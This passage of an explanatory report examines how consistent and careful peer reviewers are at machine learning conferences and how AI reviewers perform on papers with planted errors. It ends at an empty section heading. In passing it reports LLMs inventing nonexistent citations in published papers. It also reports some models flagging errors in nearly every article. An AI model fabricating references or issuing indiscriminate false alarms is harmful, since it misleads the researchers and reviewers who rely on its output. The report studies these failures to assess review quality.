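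From about 6,000 scores, Cortes and Lawrence estimated variances of 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for offsets and 1.27 for individual judgments. Once they removed the offsets, almost exactly half of the remaining variation was therefore individual. Two reviewers of the same paper have only its shared quality in common, so the expected correlation between their adjusted scores is 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50. (A correlation of 0 means that one score is no guide to the other, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly.)

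Averaging the scores of three reviewers on each committee should cut the variance of the part that is individual to each reviewer to a third, and raise the correlation between the committees' averages to about 0.75. In 2014 the correlation was only 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence simulated such committees and found that each should have accepted about 63% of the papers the other accepted, but in the real experiment each accepted only half. They noted that the experiment was small enough for chance to explain the gap. Chance became a less convincing explanation when the much larger 2021 experiment had almost the same result.

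The model probably overestimates how much of a score reflects shared quality. Reviewers on one committee read the same rebuttal and talk to one another, so their final scores converge for reasons a second committee would not share. Huang calculates that the 0.586 correlation between the 2021 committees implies a correlation of only 0.26 between single reviewers from different committees if each committee had four reviewers per paper, or 0.32 if it had three. On this estimate, between a quarter and a third of the variation in one reviewer's score would carry over to another committee. Area chairs also add some randomness when they turn scores into decisions.

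### How much an acceptance tells

The simplest way to model decisions is to treat each committee as a single noisy judge. Suppose two committees each rank the same 1,000 papers and accept their top 225, an acceptance rate of 22.5%. If they choose at random, their lists will share about 51 papers (22.5% of 225), and each will reject about 77.5% of the papers the other accepts. If their judgments are positively correlated, they will agree more often. The table gives the results, assuming those judgments follow bell curves.

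| Correlation between committees | Papers both accept, out of 1,000 | Split decisions | Accepted papers that the other committee rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random decisions) | 51 | 35% | 77.5% |
| 0.5 | 103 | 24% | 54% |
| 0.6 | 116 | 22% | 48% |
| 0.9 | 171 | 11% | 24% |

The NeurIPS results fit this model well, since the committees' scores had correlations of 0.55 and 0.586, and each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The last row shows why it would be a mistake to read too much into that rejection rate. Even with a correlation of 0.9, which would be very high for expert judgments of research, each committee would reject nearly a quarter of the papers the other accepted, because many papers lie close to the cutoff, where a small difference of opinion changes the decision.

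Acceptance by one committee therefore only partly predicts acceptance by another. In 2021, a paper that one committee had accepted had a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15% for a paper the first had rejected. In 2014 the figures were 51% and 18%. Accepted papers were thus about three times as likely as rejected ones to be accepted by the second committee, but their chances were still only about even. The second committee also rejected more than 80% of the papers the first had rejected, but much of that agreement comes from the low acceptance rate, since a committee choosing at random at the same acceptance rate would reject more than three-quarters of them.

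In *the nips experiment* (2014), Eric Price showed that the 2014 totals could fit very different accounts of which papers face the most uncertainty. Half of all submissions might be clear rejects, with the committees choosing at random among the rest, or 7% might be clear accepts, with all the others having an equal chance. These accounts have opposite implications for an author whose paper has just been rejected.

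Bast's results favour the first possibility. About 40% of the ESA papers were clear rejects, but very few were clear accepts. Nine papers were clear accepts for at least one committee. Only two of these were clear accepts for both, and four were rejected by the other committee. Serious conflicts were still rare. One paper in 51 received unanimous strong support from one committee and a likely rejection from the other. Bast found no natural cutoff among the good papers, and concluded that selection becomes more random as a conference accepts fewer of them. Beygelzimer and colleagues also expected a more selective NeurIPS to be more arbitrary.

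### Whether disagreement is growing

Both NeurIPS experiments came before the recent surge in submissions, and no conference has published a full repeat since. But ICLR makes its reviews public, which lets researchers estimate what a second committee would have decided. Huang fitted a version of the noise model to ICLR's final scores from 2017 to 2025 and simulated two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over the period, even though submissions rose about 24-fold.

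Huang's method probably underestimates disagreement. Applied to the conditions of the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, with four reviewers per paper, it predicted 21.9% split decisions instead of the actual 26.6%. Allowing for random variation in the area chairs' decisions raised the prediction to 25.7%. This comparison with the experiment may not detect models that make reviewers too noisy, because Huang found that a model with much noisier reviewers passed it, while one with much more consistent reviewers clearly failed.

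Arbuzov and colleagues used the scores that reviewers gave before any rebuttal or discussion, and reached a less reassuring conclusion. They estimate that the correlation between two reviewers' underlying judgments fell every year, from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027. They then simulated a conference that accepts the top 32% of papers on first-round scores alone. A rerun with new reviewers would have accepted 56% of the same papers in 2023 but only 47% in 2027. Over the same period, the chance that a paper in the top tenth would be rejected rose from 13% to 25%. Being in the top tenth means only that many independent reviewers would have rated the paper highly.

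The loss between 2023 and 2025 came from papers' scores moving closer together. The variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, as reviewers gave fewer clear accepts and more scores just below the threshold. The variance among reviewers of the same paper fell only slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05, so their disagreement made up a larger share of the total variation in scores. Most of the further loss in 2027 came from changes in procedure, as ICLR used four score levels instead of six and had collected fewer reviews per paper.

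### What discussion adds

The two analyses of ICLR differ partly because one uses scores recorded after the discussion. Arbuzov and colleagues found that the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 during the 2025 process, among papers that authors did not withdraw. Reviewers raised 30% of scores and lowered 1.5%. An area chair who reads the final scores therefore sees much more agreement than there was when the reviewers worked alone.

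If discussion helped reviewers find the right answer, it should bring separate committees reviewing the same paper closer together, as well as members of the same committee. At NeurIPS 2021, separate committees barely moved closer, as the correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. Arbuzov and colleagues cite two studies of medical grant reviewing with similar results. In one, discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between panels. In the other, two panels agreed no better after discussion than when the organisers averaged their scores.

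The ESA experiment's results were more mixed. Before discussion, the two committees' top 11 lists had six papers in common. The overlap rose to eight after members discussed each paper, then fell to seven after they compared and voted on the borderline papers. Bast thinks the first kind of discussion is useful and the second has very little effect, though the overlap changed by only one or two papers each time.

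Arbuzov and colleagues also simulated what would happen if reviewers adjusted their scores as they did at ICLR 2025 but learned nothing new about the papers. The simulated reviewers agreed more, but the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. An area chair therefore cannot treat convergence alone as evidence that the reviewers are right. The simulation does not show that real discussions make decisions worse, since authors sometimes correct a reviewer's mistake.

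### Scores and later citations

Citations provide a check on review scores that does not depend on a second committee's opinion. Cortes and Lawrence compared the average review scores of NeurIPS 2014 submissions with the logarithm of their citation counts seven years later. Using the logarithm keeps a few very famous papers from dominating the result. Review scores did not predict citations among the 414 accepted papers, where the correlation was 0.05 with a standard error of about the same size.

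Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, many of which had appeared at other leading venues. In this group the correlation was 0.22, which is weak but very unlikely to be due to chance. The most cited of the rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

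The result for accepted papers is easy to overinterpret because all of these papers had fairly high scores, and a measure predicts less within a narrow range than across a wide one. Height, for example, might hardly predict which players on a basketball team score most, even though it helped them all get on the team. Looking at all submissions together would avoid this problem, but accepted papers appeared earlier, and presentation at NeurIPS probably brought them extra readers, so they would have collected more citations even if the committee had chosen at random.

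Two other parts of the review form predicted citations better than the main score did. Among accepted papers, reviewers' answers to a separate question about potential impact had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, and their confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clarity explains the link between confidence and citations, since a well-explained paper makes reviewers surer of their judgment and is easier for other researchers to use.

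Citations are a poor measure of quality. They depend on how many people work on a topic, how well known the authors are, and whether a paper supplies a dataset or software that others need, so a flawed but convenient benchmark may gather thousands of citations while a correct proof in a small field gathers ten. Researchers also cite papers to criticise them. NeurIPS distinguished quality from impact in its instructions, giving the example of a technically strong paper that was unlikely to lead to much further research. The citation results are therefore evidence of how well reviewers predict influence, but little evidence of whether they recognise sound work.

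### Why reviewers disagree

The noise model uses a single term for everything that one reviewer sees differently from the others about a particular paper. That term combines several kinds of disagreement, and only some of them mean that a reviewer has made a mistake.

Some reviewers are stricter than others. This difference is the easiest to measure, because a strict reviewer gives low scores to paper after paper. It accounted for only about 9% of the variance in the 2014 scores, and organisers can partly correct for it. Differences between research areas may be harder to correct. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, found that ICLR papers with the same average score had different chances of acceptance depending on their topic. An area chair may therefore be wrong to assume that a 6 means the same thing in every area.

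Reviewers also attach different weights to a paper's merits. Two reviewers can agree that a method is new and its experiments are thin, yet one recommends acceptance for the novelty and the other recommends rejection for the lack of rigour. NeurIPS 2014 asked reviewers to comment on quality, clarity, originality and significance but let each reviewer decide how to combine these into one score. Cortes and Lawrence suggested scoring the aspects separately and letting the program committee decide how to weight them. ICML's current form does only part of this, since reviewers still choose their own overall recommendation.

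Separate scores would not remove all the disagreement, because reviewers also differ about the individual aspects. Bast classified the reasons given in 306 ESA reviews. When at least two reviewers commented on a paper's write-up, one praised it and another criticised it in 26% of cases, compared with 44% if their opinions had been random. The figures were similar for the quality of the results and of the evaluation. Correctness was a deciding factor in only 18 reviews, so the committees mostly disagreed about matters on which neither could prove the other wrong.

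Careless reading is a different matter, because a reviewer who misses a false step in a proof has made a mistake. Tests with planted errors measure such mistakes better than repeated reviews do. In 2014, reviews that arrived after the deadline were slightly shorter, less confident and more generous than the others, but the experiment was too small to show whether they made the committees less consistent. The steady scatter among ICLR scores does not show that reviewers read as carefully as before. An overloaded reviewer who has only skimmed a paper might choose a score near the threshold to be safe. If many did so, papers would receive more similar scores, as Arbuzov and colleagues found. It is unclear from their data whether this happened or whether there were really more middling papers.

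Finally, some disagreement reflects uncertainty that more careful reviewing would not remove. When NeurIPS 2014 asked the two committees whether a paper might have a major impact, their answers had a correlation of only 0.27, about half that of their main scores. The yes-or-no format probably lowered the correlation. Still, nobody can know which of several promising methods will work at a larger scale, and a committee that turns one down has not necessarily reviewed it badly. Expertise helps only a little with such questions. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, the correlation between two confident reviewers at ICLR 2023 was 0.27, compared with 0.20 between two unconfident ones, and the difference had narrowed by 2025.

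### What human verdicts can show about an AI reviewer

The consistency experiments show why predicting human scores or decisions is a poor test of AI reviewers, though researchers often use it. At NeurIPS 2021, two committees agreed on 77.0% of papers, a figure that impressed Leike, but a program that rejected every paper would have matched 77.3% of a committee's decisions. In 2014, the committees agreed on 74.1% of papers, and rejecting every paper would have matched 73.8% of decisions.

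Even an AI with perfect judgment would match a committee's decisions only slightly more often than one that rejects every paper. Perfect judgment here means predicting exactly the average score that a very large number of reviewers would give each paper. If the correlation between two human committees is between 0.5 and 0.6 and each accepts 22.5% of papers, this AI would match only 81% to 84% of one committee's decisions. It would reject more than a third of the papers that the committee accepted. Rejecting every paper would match 77.5% of the decisions, which is only about four to six percentage points lower.

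Correlations between scores leave more room to tell good AI reviewers from bad ones, but they also have a ceiling. Jiang and Ng report in *Tech Overview* that their AI reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.42 with one human's on ICLR 2025 papers, compared with 0.41 between two humans. They suggest that the system is approaching human-level performance. The noise model implies that an AI that knew the shared quality exactly would reach about 0.64, the square root of 0.41. So the AI predicts a reviewer's score about as well as another reviewer does, which is a modest standard because human reviewers agree so little.

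Researchers can raise the highest agreement an AI could reach by comparing it with the average of many reviewers, but averaging doesn't remove errors the reviewers share. If most reviewers are impressed by unnecessary mathematics, papers that contain it will get higher average scores, and an AI that predicts the average perfectly will favor them too. An AI that finds a fatal error every reviewer overlooked will be scored lower for disagreeing with them. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist who studies peer review, argued in a NeurIPS session that past scores are subjective and biased, and may not capture what peer review is for. The session's slides appear in Khuong, Guyon and colleagues (2025), *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review*.

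Two reviews can also make the same recommendation while identifying entirely different problems, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) note in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They found only 3.1% overlap between the criticisms of different human reviewers.

Cortes and Lawrence point out that consistent decisions can still be wrong. For example, two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly but choose badly. They add that if a conference is going to make errors, it may be better for them to vary, so that the same kind of paper does not lose every time. At present, an author whose good paper gets three unsympathetic reviewers can submit it elsewhere and hope for better luck. If every conference relied on the same LLM, their decisions would be much more consistent, but a paper that the LLM misjudged would be misjudged everywhere.

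## How closely human reviewers read

How much reviewers agree about a paper does not show how closely they read it. The most direct way to find out is to give them a paper with a known mistake. Nihar Shah's team did this at a leading machine learning conference, and only one of the 79 reviews identified the mistake.

### An experiment with planted errors

Shah described the experiment, which took place between 2022 and 2024, in the NeurIPS session slides from Khuong and colleagues. The researchers wrote a paper and made three variants, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. They put the errors in the main text, so reviewers could not have missed them just by skipping an appendix. The conference's program chairs collaborated on the study, and the reviews came from the normal review process, so reviewers were judging a whole paper rather than searching for one mistake.

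Makkuni (2025), in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, reports from a talk by Shah that one error was blatant, one less apparent and one extremely subtle. Fifty-four reviewers made no comment on the flawed section, 19 thought it was sound, and one wrote that it looked "really fishy". These numbers add up to only 74, and Makkuni links them to the blatant error alone, so the breakdown is less certain than the overall result, which Kim and colleagues also cite. If the breakdown is roughly right, the 19 are more worrying than the 54, because they gave the area chair false reassurance, while those who made no comment may have skipped the section or had more pressing complaints.

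The researchers also gave the variants to GPT-4. It found one error every time, found a second only sometimes, when they directed it to the relevant part of the paper, and never found the third. A useful follow-up would be to direct human reviewers to the flawed section in the same way. If they then saw the error, they had missed it through inattention, and if they still missed it, they more likely lacked the expertise to recognize it.

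Shah warns that the result may not generalise. All 79 reviews concerned versions of a single paper, and reviewers might do much better on another topic or with another kind of mistake. The number of reviews is a smaller weakness, because if each reviewer had had a 10% chance of catching the error, the chance of so few catching it would have been only about 1 in 400.

Reviewers caught more in a much larger experiment in medicine. *Keep calm and carry on* recounts how researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three articles and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each article, and on average they found about three of the nine major errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that reviewers in several controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors or weaknesses.

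The kind of paper may explain part of the gap. The *BMJ* articles reported randomised trials of treatments, which have well-known weak points. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* tells reviewers to check, for example, whether patients were really allocated at random and how many dropped out. A reviewer of a new machine learning method has fewer standard checks to make. One in 79 is probably too pessimistic as a general estimate for machine learning, but even the medical reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors.

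### What gets past reviewers in practice

LLMs sometimes cite works that do not exist. These fake citations are useful for studying peer review because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, even without knowing the field.

GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, found 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), the company scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers with a tool that flags references it cannot find through web searches, academic databases or the links given. Its staff then checked each flagged reference to rule out real but obscure sources and temporary gaps in the databases. About 1.1% of the scanned papers contained at least one invented reference, although three to five people had reviewed each paper and NeurIPS treats such references as grounds for rejection.

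GPTZero used the same tool on papers that ICLR 2026 was still reviewing. In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues report scanning 300 papers. According to BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations*, 50 of them, or one in six, had at least one obviously invented citation. GPTZero blames all the reviewers of these papers in its headline, but BetaKit quotes the company as saying that most of the reviewers missed the fakes. The 300 papers were less than 2% of the submissions, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The rate also can't be compared with the NeurIPS rate, because ICLR could still reject these papers.

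Estimates of invented references depend heavily on the standard of proof. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at NeurIPS and a computer security conference in 2025 had at least two *likely* invented references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented after conservative manual checks.

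The rise in invented references is clearer than their exact rate. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, with half of these papers coming from the most recent conference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references across the sciences and conservatively estimated that 146,932 were invented in 2025 alone, of which journals caught only a fraction.

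These counts show that reviewers often do not check references, but they are weak evidence of whether reviewers read the argument. Looking up 50 references at a minute each would take most of an hour. The whole review takes perhaps three hours, and a reviewer might reasonably spend that hour on the proofs instead. Counts of accepted papers also leave out papers that were rejected because reviewers caught fake references. Conferences can use software for most of this checking, with a person looking only at the references the program cannot find.

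Technical mistakes also get through peer review. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used GPT-5 to search published papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and TMLR for objective mistakes in formulas, calculations, figures and tables. Human experts examined 316 suspected mistakes and confirmed 263. Most were fairly minor, and a careful reviewer may notice a wrong subscript but not think it worth mentioning. The planted errors are better evidence of poor checking because they undermined a main claim of the paper.

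### Signs of low effort

Nobody observes reviewers while they read, so conferences have to infer effort from what reviewers submit. The workload looks feasible. ICLR reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference, or about four each. At three hours per review, each reviewer would have spent less than 13 hours. ICML 2026 needed about five reviews from each person. But ICLR reviewers probably wrote closer to three each the year before, since submissions grew much faster than the pool of reviewers. Many people also review for several conferences a year.

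The three-hour figure is an assumption. In a *BMJ* trial reported in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers took an average of just under two hours per manuscript. The standard deviation was more than an hour, so some reviewers spent far less time than others.

Some reviews never arrive. ICML sought four reviewers for each paper in its main track but received an average of 3.8 reviews, even though area chairs brought in 486 more reviewers after reviewing had begun. Withdrawn papers may explain some of the shortfall, so it doesn't show exactly how many reviewers failed to submit. Late reviews may also be less careful, since those at NeurIPS 2014 were slightly shorter than the rest and their reviewers were slightly less confident.

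Reviewers' own confidence ratings are more informative. Kim and colleagues found that these averaged about 3.6 out of 5 at ICML 2026, where only reviewers who gave a 5 were claiming to have checked the mathematics carefully.

AI-written text tends to appear alongside other signs of low engagement. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* estimates that LLMs had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews from four conferences held in 2023 and 2024. The share was higher in reviews with low confidence, in reviews submitted close to the deadline, and among reviewers who were less likely to answer the authors' rebuttals. This pattern could mean that reviewers were short of time, or that they did not understand the paper and had little to say about it.

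The length of a review is a poor measure of the reviewer's effort. The slides from Khuong and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which researchers padded reviews by repeating the paper's abstract and the reviewer's own answers to the form. The padding added no useful information, yet other researchers gave the padded reviews an average score of 4.29 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the originals. A short review that identifies a false step in a proof may look like less work than two pages of summary, but it is more useful to an area chair.

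Wilder, an area chair, finds most NeurIPS reviews not particularly helpful in deciding whether to accept a paper and relies on a smaller number of very informative ones.

### Effort, time and expertise

A reviewer can miss an error through lack of effort, time or expertise, and each problem needs a different remedy. A penalty might make a lazy expert read the proof, but it will not give a busy expert more time or teach a newcomer the mathematics. The planted errors and invented references do not show which of these was the cause.

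There is good evidence from patent offices that reviewers are less thorough when they have less time. Naito cites a study of patent examiners, whose promotions reduce the hours they can spend on each application. After a promotion, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Promoted examiners presumably have more experience, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to explain the change. In Kim and colleagues' survey of ICML reviewers, workload was also one of the main reasons for breaking the rules on LLM use.

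Expertise is harder to separate from other factors. Conferences that require authors to review get more reviewers, but not necessarily more who understand a given paper. Short training courses do not seem to help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines four medical trials of training, mentoring or feedback, with 616 reviewers, and finds no effect on the quality of reviews. The trials varied widely and left a lot of uncertainty, and a workshop does not give reviewers the expertise that years of research do.

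The review form may also make errors harder to find. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people assess each criterion less well when they judge several at once, and ICML asks every reviewer to score four. A conference could instead ask one reviewer to check only the central proof or experiment, which would help a reviewer who is willing and competent but has too much to assess at once.

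### What conferences have tried

ICML makes reviewing compulsory, penalizes neglect and gives the best reviewers free registration. These incentives probably help fill the reviewing pool, but ICML did not assign them randomly, so its results cannot show whether they make people read more carefully.

Conferences can also reward or penalise reviewers only for what organisers can see. An organiser can tell that a review is late or missing, but needs to know the paper well to tell that a long, punctual review missed the paper's main error. A reviewer who fears a penalty can avoid it by submitting an LLM's review on time. If area chairs prefer longer reviews, as people did in the padding experiment, awards can also go to long reviews that miss important errors.

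Another approach is to reduce the number of papers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five submissions for 2027. Its program committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that submissions would also be public under their authors' names and that each would need a video of an author explaining the work. Even so, the public list contained 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 in previous years. There might have been more without the rules, but a limit on each author does not stop more authors from submitting.

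Naito gives a simple account of why recruiting more reviewers may not be enough. Thorough review is possible only if

*number of papers × time needed per paper ≤ total reviewing time available*

If demand for reviewing grows by a fixed percentage each year, any one-off increase in reviewing time will eventually run out. Suppose demand equals the available reviewing time today, and the conference then doubles that time. With annual growth *g*, the extra time lasts log 2 / log(1 + *g*) years. That is 2.6 years at 30% growth, but only about 11 months at the 115% growth ICLR saw between its 2026 and 2027 conferences. Growth that fast cannot last, and Naito presents the formula as a hypothesis that nobody has fitted to real data. Still, it shows why limits on submissions, if they hold down the total, can help more than recruiting more reviewers again.

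### What a human in the loop can check

Rules for AI often rely on a "human in the loop", a person who checks the system's output before it takes effect. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that people oversee high-risk systems and be able to detect when something is wrong. In peer review, a person can check an AI's judgment of a paper only after reading at least the relevant part of the paper.

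A competent reviewer can dismiss an AI's false complaint about an equation by checking that equation, but has to read the whole paper critically to notice a flaw the AI missed. A reviewer who does neither can judge only whether the AI's criticisms sound plausible.

Suppose again that 100 papers each contain one serious flaw and an AI misses 40 of them. If four people also review every paper, and each is as likely to spot a flaw as the *BMJ* reviewers were, together they should catch about 30 of the 40. At the rate of one in 79, they should catch two. Four reviewers could therefore be a strong safeguard or almost none. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume that the reviewers' misses are independent of one another and of the AI's, and a subtle flaw is likely to escape everyone.

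Better AI could make people less careful. Naito points to evidence that reviewers check less when errors are rare, and miss a larger share of them. An area chair who has found nothing wrong with the last 30 AI reviews has little reason to check the next one against the paper's appendix.

ICML holds reviewers fully responsible for everything in their reviews, whatever AI tools they used. Naito cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who are held responsible for a system's failures without having real control over it. A reviewer with time to read the paper can avoid this by checking the AI's claims, but one who has only 20 minutes will mostly vouch for a judgment they have not tested.

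## Tests of AI reviewers on papers with known errors

A reviewer who passes on an AI's judgment without checking it depends on the AI being right. Researchers can partly measure how reliable the AI is by planting errors in papers, as Shah's team did when it gave GPT-4 three flawed versions of one paper. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes another early test, in which Liu and Shah put one error into each of 13 computer science papers and LLMs found seven of the errors. Several tests published in 2026 are much larger.

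### How researchers build a planted-error test

Most of these tests follow the same steps.

1. Researchers choose papers that are probably sound, such as papers that a conference has accepted.
2. An LLM rewrites a passage so that the paper contains a specific mistake.
3. People or programs check that the change really is an error and that the altered file still produces a readable paper.
4. An AI reviewer receives the altered paper and writes a review, with no hint of where to look.
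5. A judge, usually another LLM, compares the review with a record of the change and decides whether the review identified it.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, give examples of the changes. One astrophysics paper reported a speedup of about 200 times, from 13 hours to 4 minutes. In the altered version, the 4 minutes became 6, which no longer fits the other two numbers. In another paper, the abstract now mentions 140 dwarf galaxies while the body still lists 14. In a third, an equation multiplies terms that it should add. An attentive reader could catch all three from the paper alone. Other changes are harder to catch, such as a result quoted from an earlier study as 16.5% when that study reported 14.3%.

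The third step is the hardest. A program can confirm that the file compiles, but someone has to understand the paper to tell whether a changed sentence is now wrong or just different.

### Errors found and false alarms

The most common result is the share of errors found, which researchers call *recall*:

*share found = planted errors the review identified ÷ all planted errors*

A reviewer could get a perfect score on this measure by objecting to every sentence, and some LLMs have come close to doing so. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) gave three models the full text of articles from eight journals and asked about "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B reported such errors in almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B in more than 90% of the articles from six of the journals, so an editor would learn almost nothing from their warnings. Both are small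 models by current standards.

A test therefore also needs a false-alarm rate, which researchers can measure on unaltered copies of the papers:

*false-alarm rate = reported flaws that are not there ÷ all reported flaws*

Suppose two AI reviewers each receive ten papers with one planted error apiece, along with the ten originals.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found, out of 10 | 9 | 6 |
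| Flaws reported per original paper | 20 | 2 |
| False reports per original paper | 12 | 0.2 |
| False-alarm rate | 60% | 10% |

Reviewer A does better on the first row, but an area chair with 14 similar papers would get about 280 reports from it, of which 168 would be false. At ten minutes per report, checking them all would take 47 hours, compared with less than five hours for Reviewer B's 28 reports. An area chair without that much time would have to ignore Reviewer A's reports or trust them without checking.

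Which reviewer is more useful depends on the user. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) recommends focusing on false alarms when they add a lot of work or undermine confidence in the tool, and on the share of errors found when people want thorough coverage. An author with a month until the deadline might well prefer Reviewer A.

### How many planted errors AI reviewers find

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) ran the official AI reviews at AAAI-26. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, they tested their system on 783 errors planted in 120 papers from the previous year's conference, and compared it with an LLM that wrote its review from a single prompt. Their system examines a paper in five stages, covering its story (the problem and claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It can run code and search the web, and it criticises and revises its own draft.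 It found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for the single-prompt LLM. The difference was largest for errors in the story, where it found 67% and the single-prompt LLM found 35%.

The extra stages also meant that errors found in an earlier stage could be left out of the final review. The significance stage identified 53% of significance errors, but the final review mentioned only 45%. An area chair reading the final review would have no way of knowing that an earlier stage had found the missing errors.

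In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 logical contradictions in 257 papers from five AI conferences. To separate contradictions of a paper's main claims from contradictions of minor details, they had an LLM map how each paper's claims, evidence and methods depend on one another. They treated a contradiction as more serious when fewer links separated it from a main claim. Their own system, which makes three passes over a paper before writing a review, found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times the share that the next best system found.

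This comparison partly reflects a difference in underlying models, since Teo and colleagues used Claude models and the competing systems used GPT models. One competing system improved considerably when given the same Claude model, but it still did much worse than the new system. Teo and colleagues also counted a contradiction as found if any one of four reviews identified it. To reproduce the result, a conference would have to collect four reviews per paper and have someone read them.

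In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models quickly found the first set of errors, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting information that readers need. The best system, GPT-5.5, then found 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial service called Reviewer3, found 30. All the systems together found 93, but running the same model three times revealed no additional errors.

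Repeated runs can also create a lot of work for the person who reads the results. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports ten possible flaws per run and has a 10% chance of including the critical one. After ten runs, a person would have to go through about 100 reported flaws to find one critical error.

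Zubeldia and colleagues tested 12 systems on 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints. Their own system, Skepthical, found the largest share of the astrophysics errors (71%), and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found the largest share of the machine learning errors (81%). With a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 64% of the machine learning errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11%. With a prompt of nearly 1,000 lines, they found 81%, 72% and 51%. An area chair who learns only that a reviewer consulted "an LLM" therefore knows very little about how thoroughly the paper was checked.

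Detailed instructions also affected whether a system used its tools. Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs, ran no checks on the astrophysics papers when given the one-sentence request and found 29% of the errors. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 multi-line scripts and found 61%.

Training a model on human reviews did not make it good at finding errors. OpenReviewer-8B, trained on about 79,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, found less than 2% of the errors in either field. Its small size may explain much of this, but human reviews also seldom identify such errors, so a model that imitates them has few examples to learn from.

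| Test | Papers | Planted errors | Best result | False alarms measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | 120, AI | 783 | 64% | No |
| Teo and colleagues | 257, AI | 1,164 | Over 70% for main claims | No |
| Litvak | 10, psychology | 100 | 71% | No |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 30, astrophysics and machine learning | 357 | 71% and 81% | Yes |

The percentages cannot be compared directly with one another, because the studies used different errors, models and rules for counting a success. They are well above the results for human reviewers in Shah's experiment and the *BMJ* trial, but those reviewers read different papers with different errors. None of the four studies gave its altered papers to human reviewers or tested whether an area chair would believe a correct criticism in an AI review.

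### Which errors AI reviewers miss

The errors that AI reviewers found least often were misquoted sources in astrophysics, problems of significance in the AAAI papers, and missing information in psychology. To find any of these errors, a reviewer needs to know something that is not in the paper.

A reviewer usually has to open a source to notice that it has been misquoted. Skepthical always tries to download the cited papers it checks, and it found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics. No other system found more than 27%. Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers but never did. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, where three systems that were not required to consult the sources found 58% to 60% of the citation errors. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned more of the machine learning literature. More of the errors in that field,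 such as crediting a famous method to the wrong paper, could also be recognised from general knowledge.

All seven errors that no system found in Litvak's test were omissions, which are hard to notice because the remaining text can still read well. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration (a public plan of the analysis, filed in advance) and a statement that the authors had reported every measure and data exclusion. A careful reviewer would have asked for this information, because without it readers cannot rule out that the authors ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

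The results for mathematics are less consistent. The best systems in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues found 76% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics and 91% in machine learning. But in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested systems in eight fields, from genomics to econometrics, and the best one did worse on mathematics than on other errors. It found 72% of all planted errors, including 85% of flaws in experiments and 83% of false claims, but only 47% of small changes to equations and numbers. The researchers ran the models without extended reasoning, which may have hurt them most on calculations.

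Zubeldia and colleagues planted subtle, clear and blatant versions of each type of error, and nearly every system found more of the blatant ones. The three strongest systems still found between 57% and 73% of the subtle ones. The subtle errors varied in importance, from "affect" in place of "effect", which a good reviewer might ignore, to a reversed sign in an equation, which could ruin a proof. The test by Teo and colleagues is more informative about importance. In that test, the AI reviewers more often found contradictions that were closer to a main claim.

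### False alarms on unaltered papers

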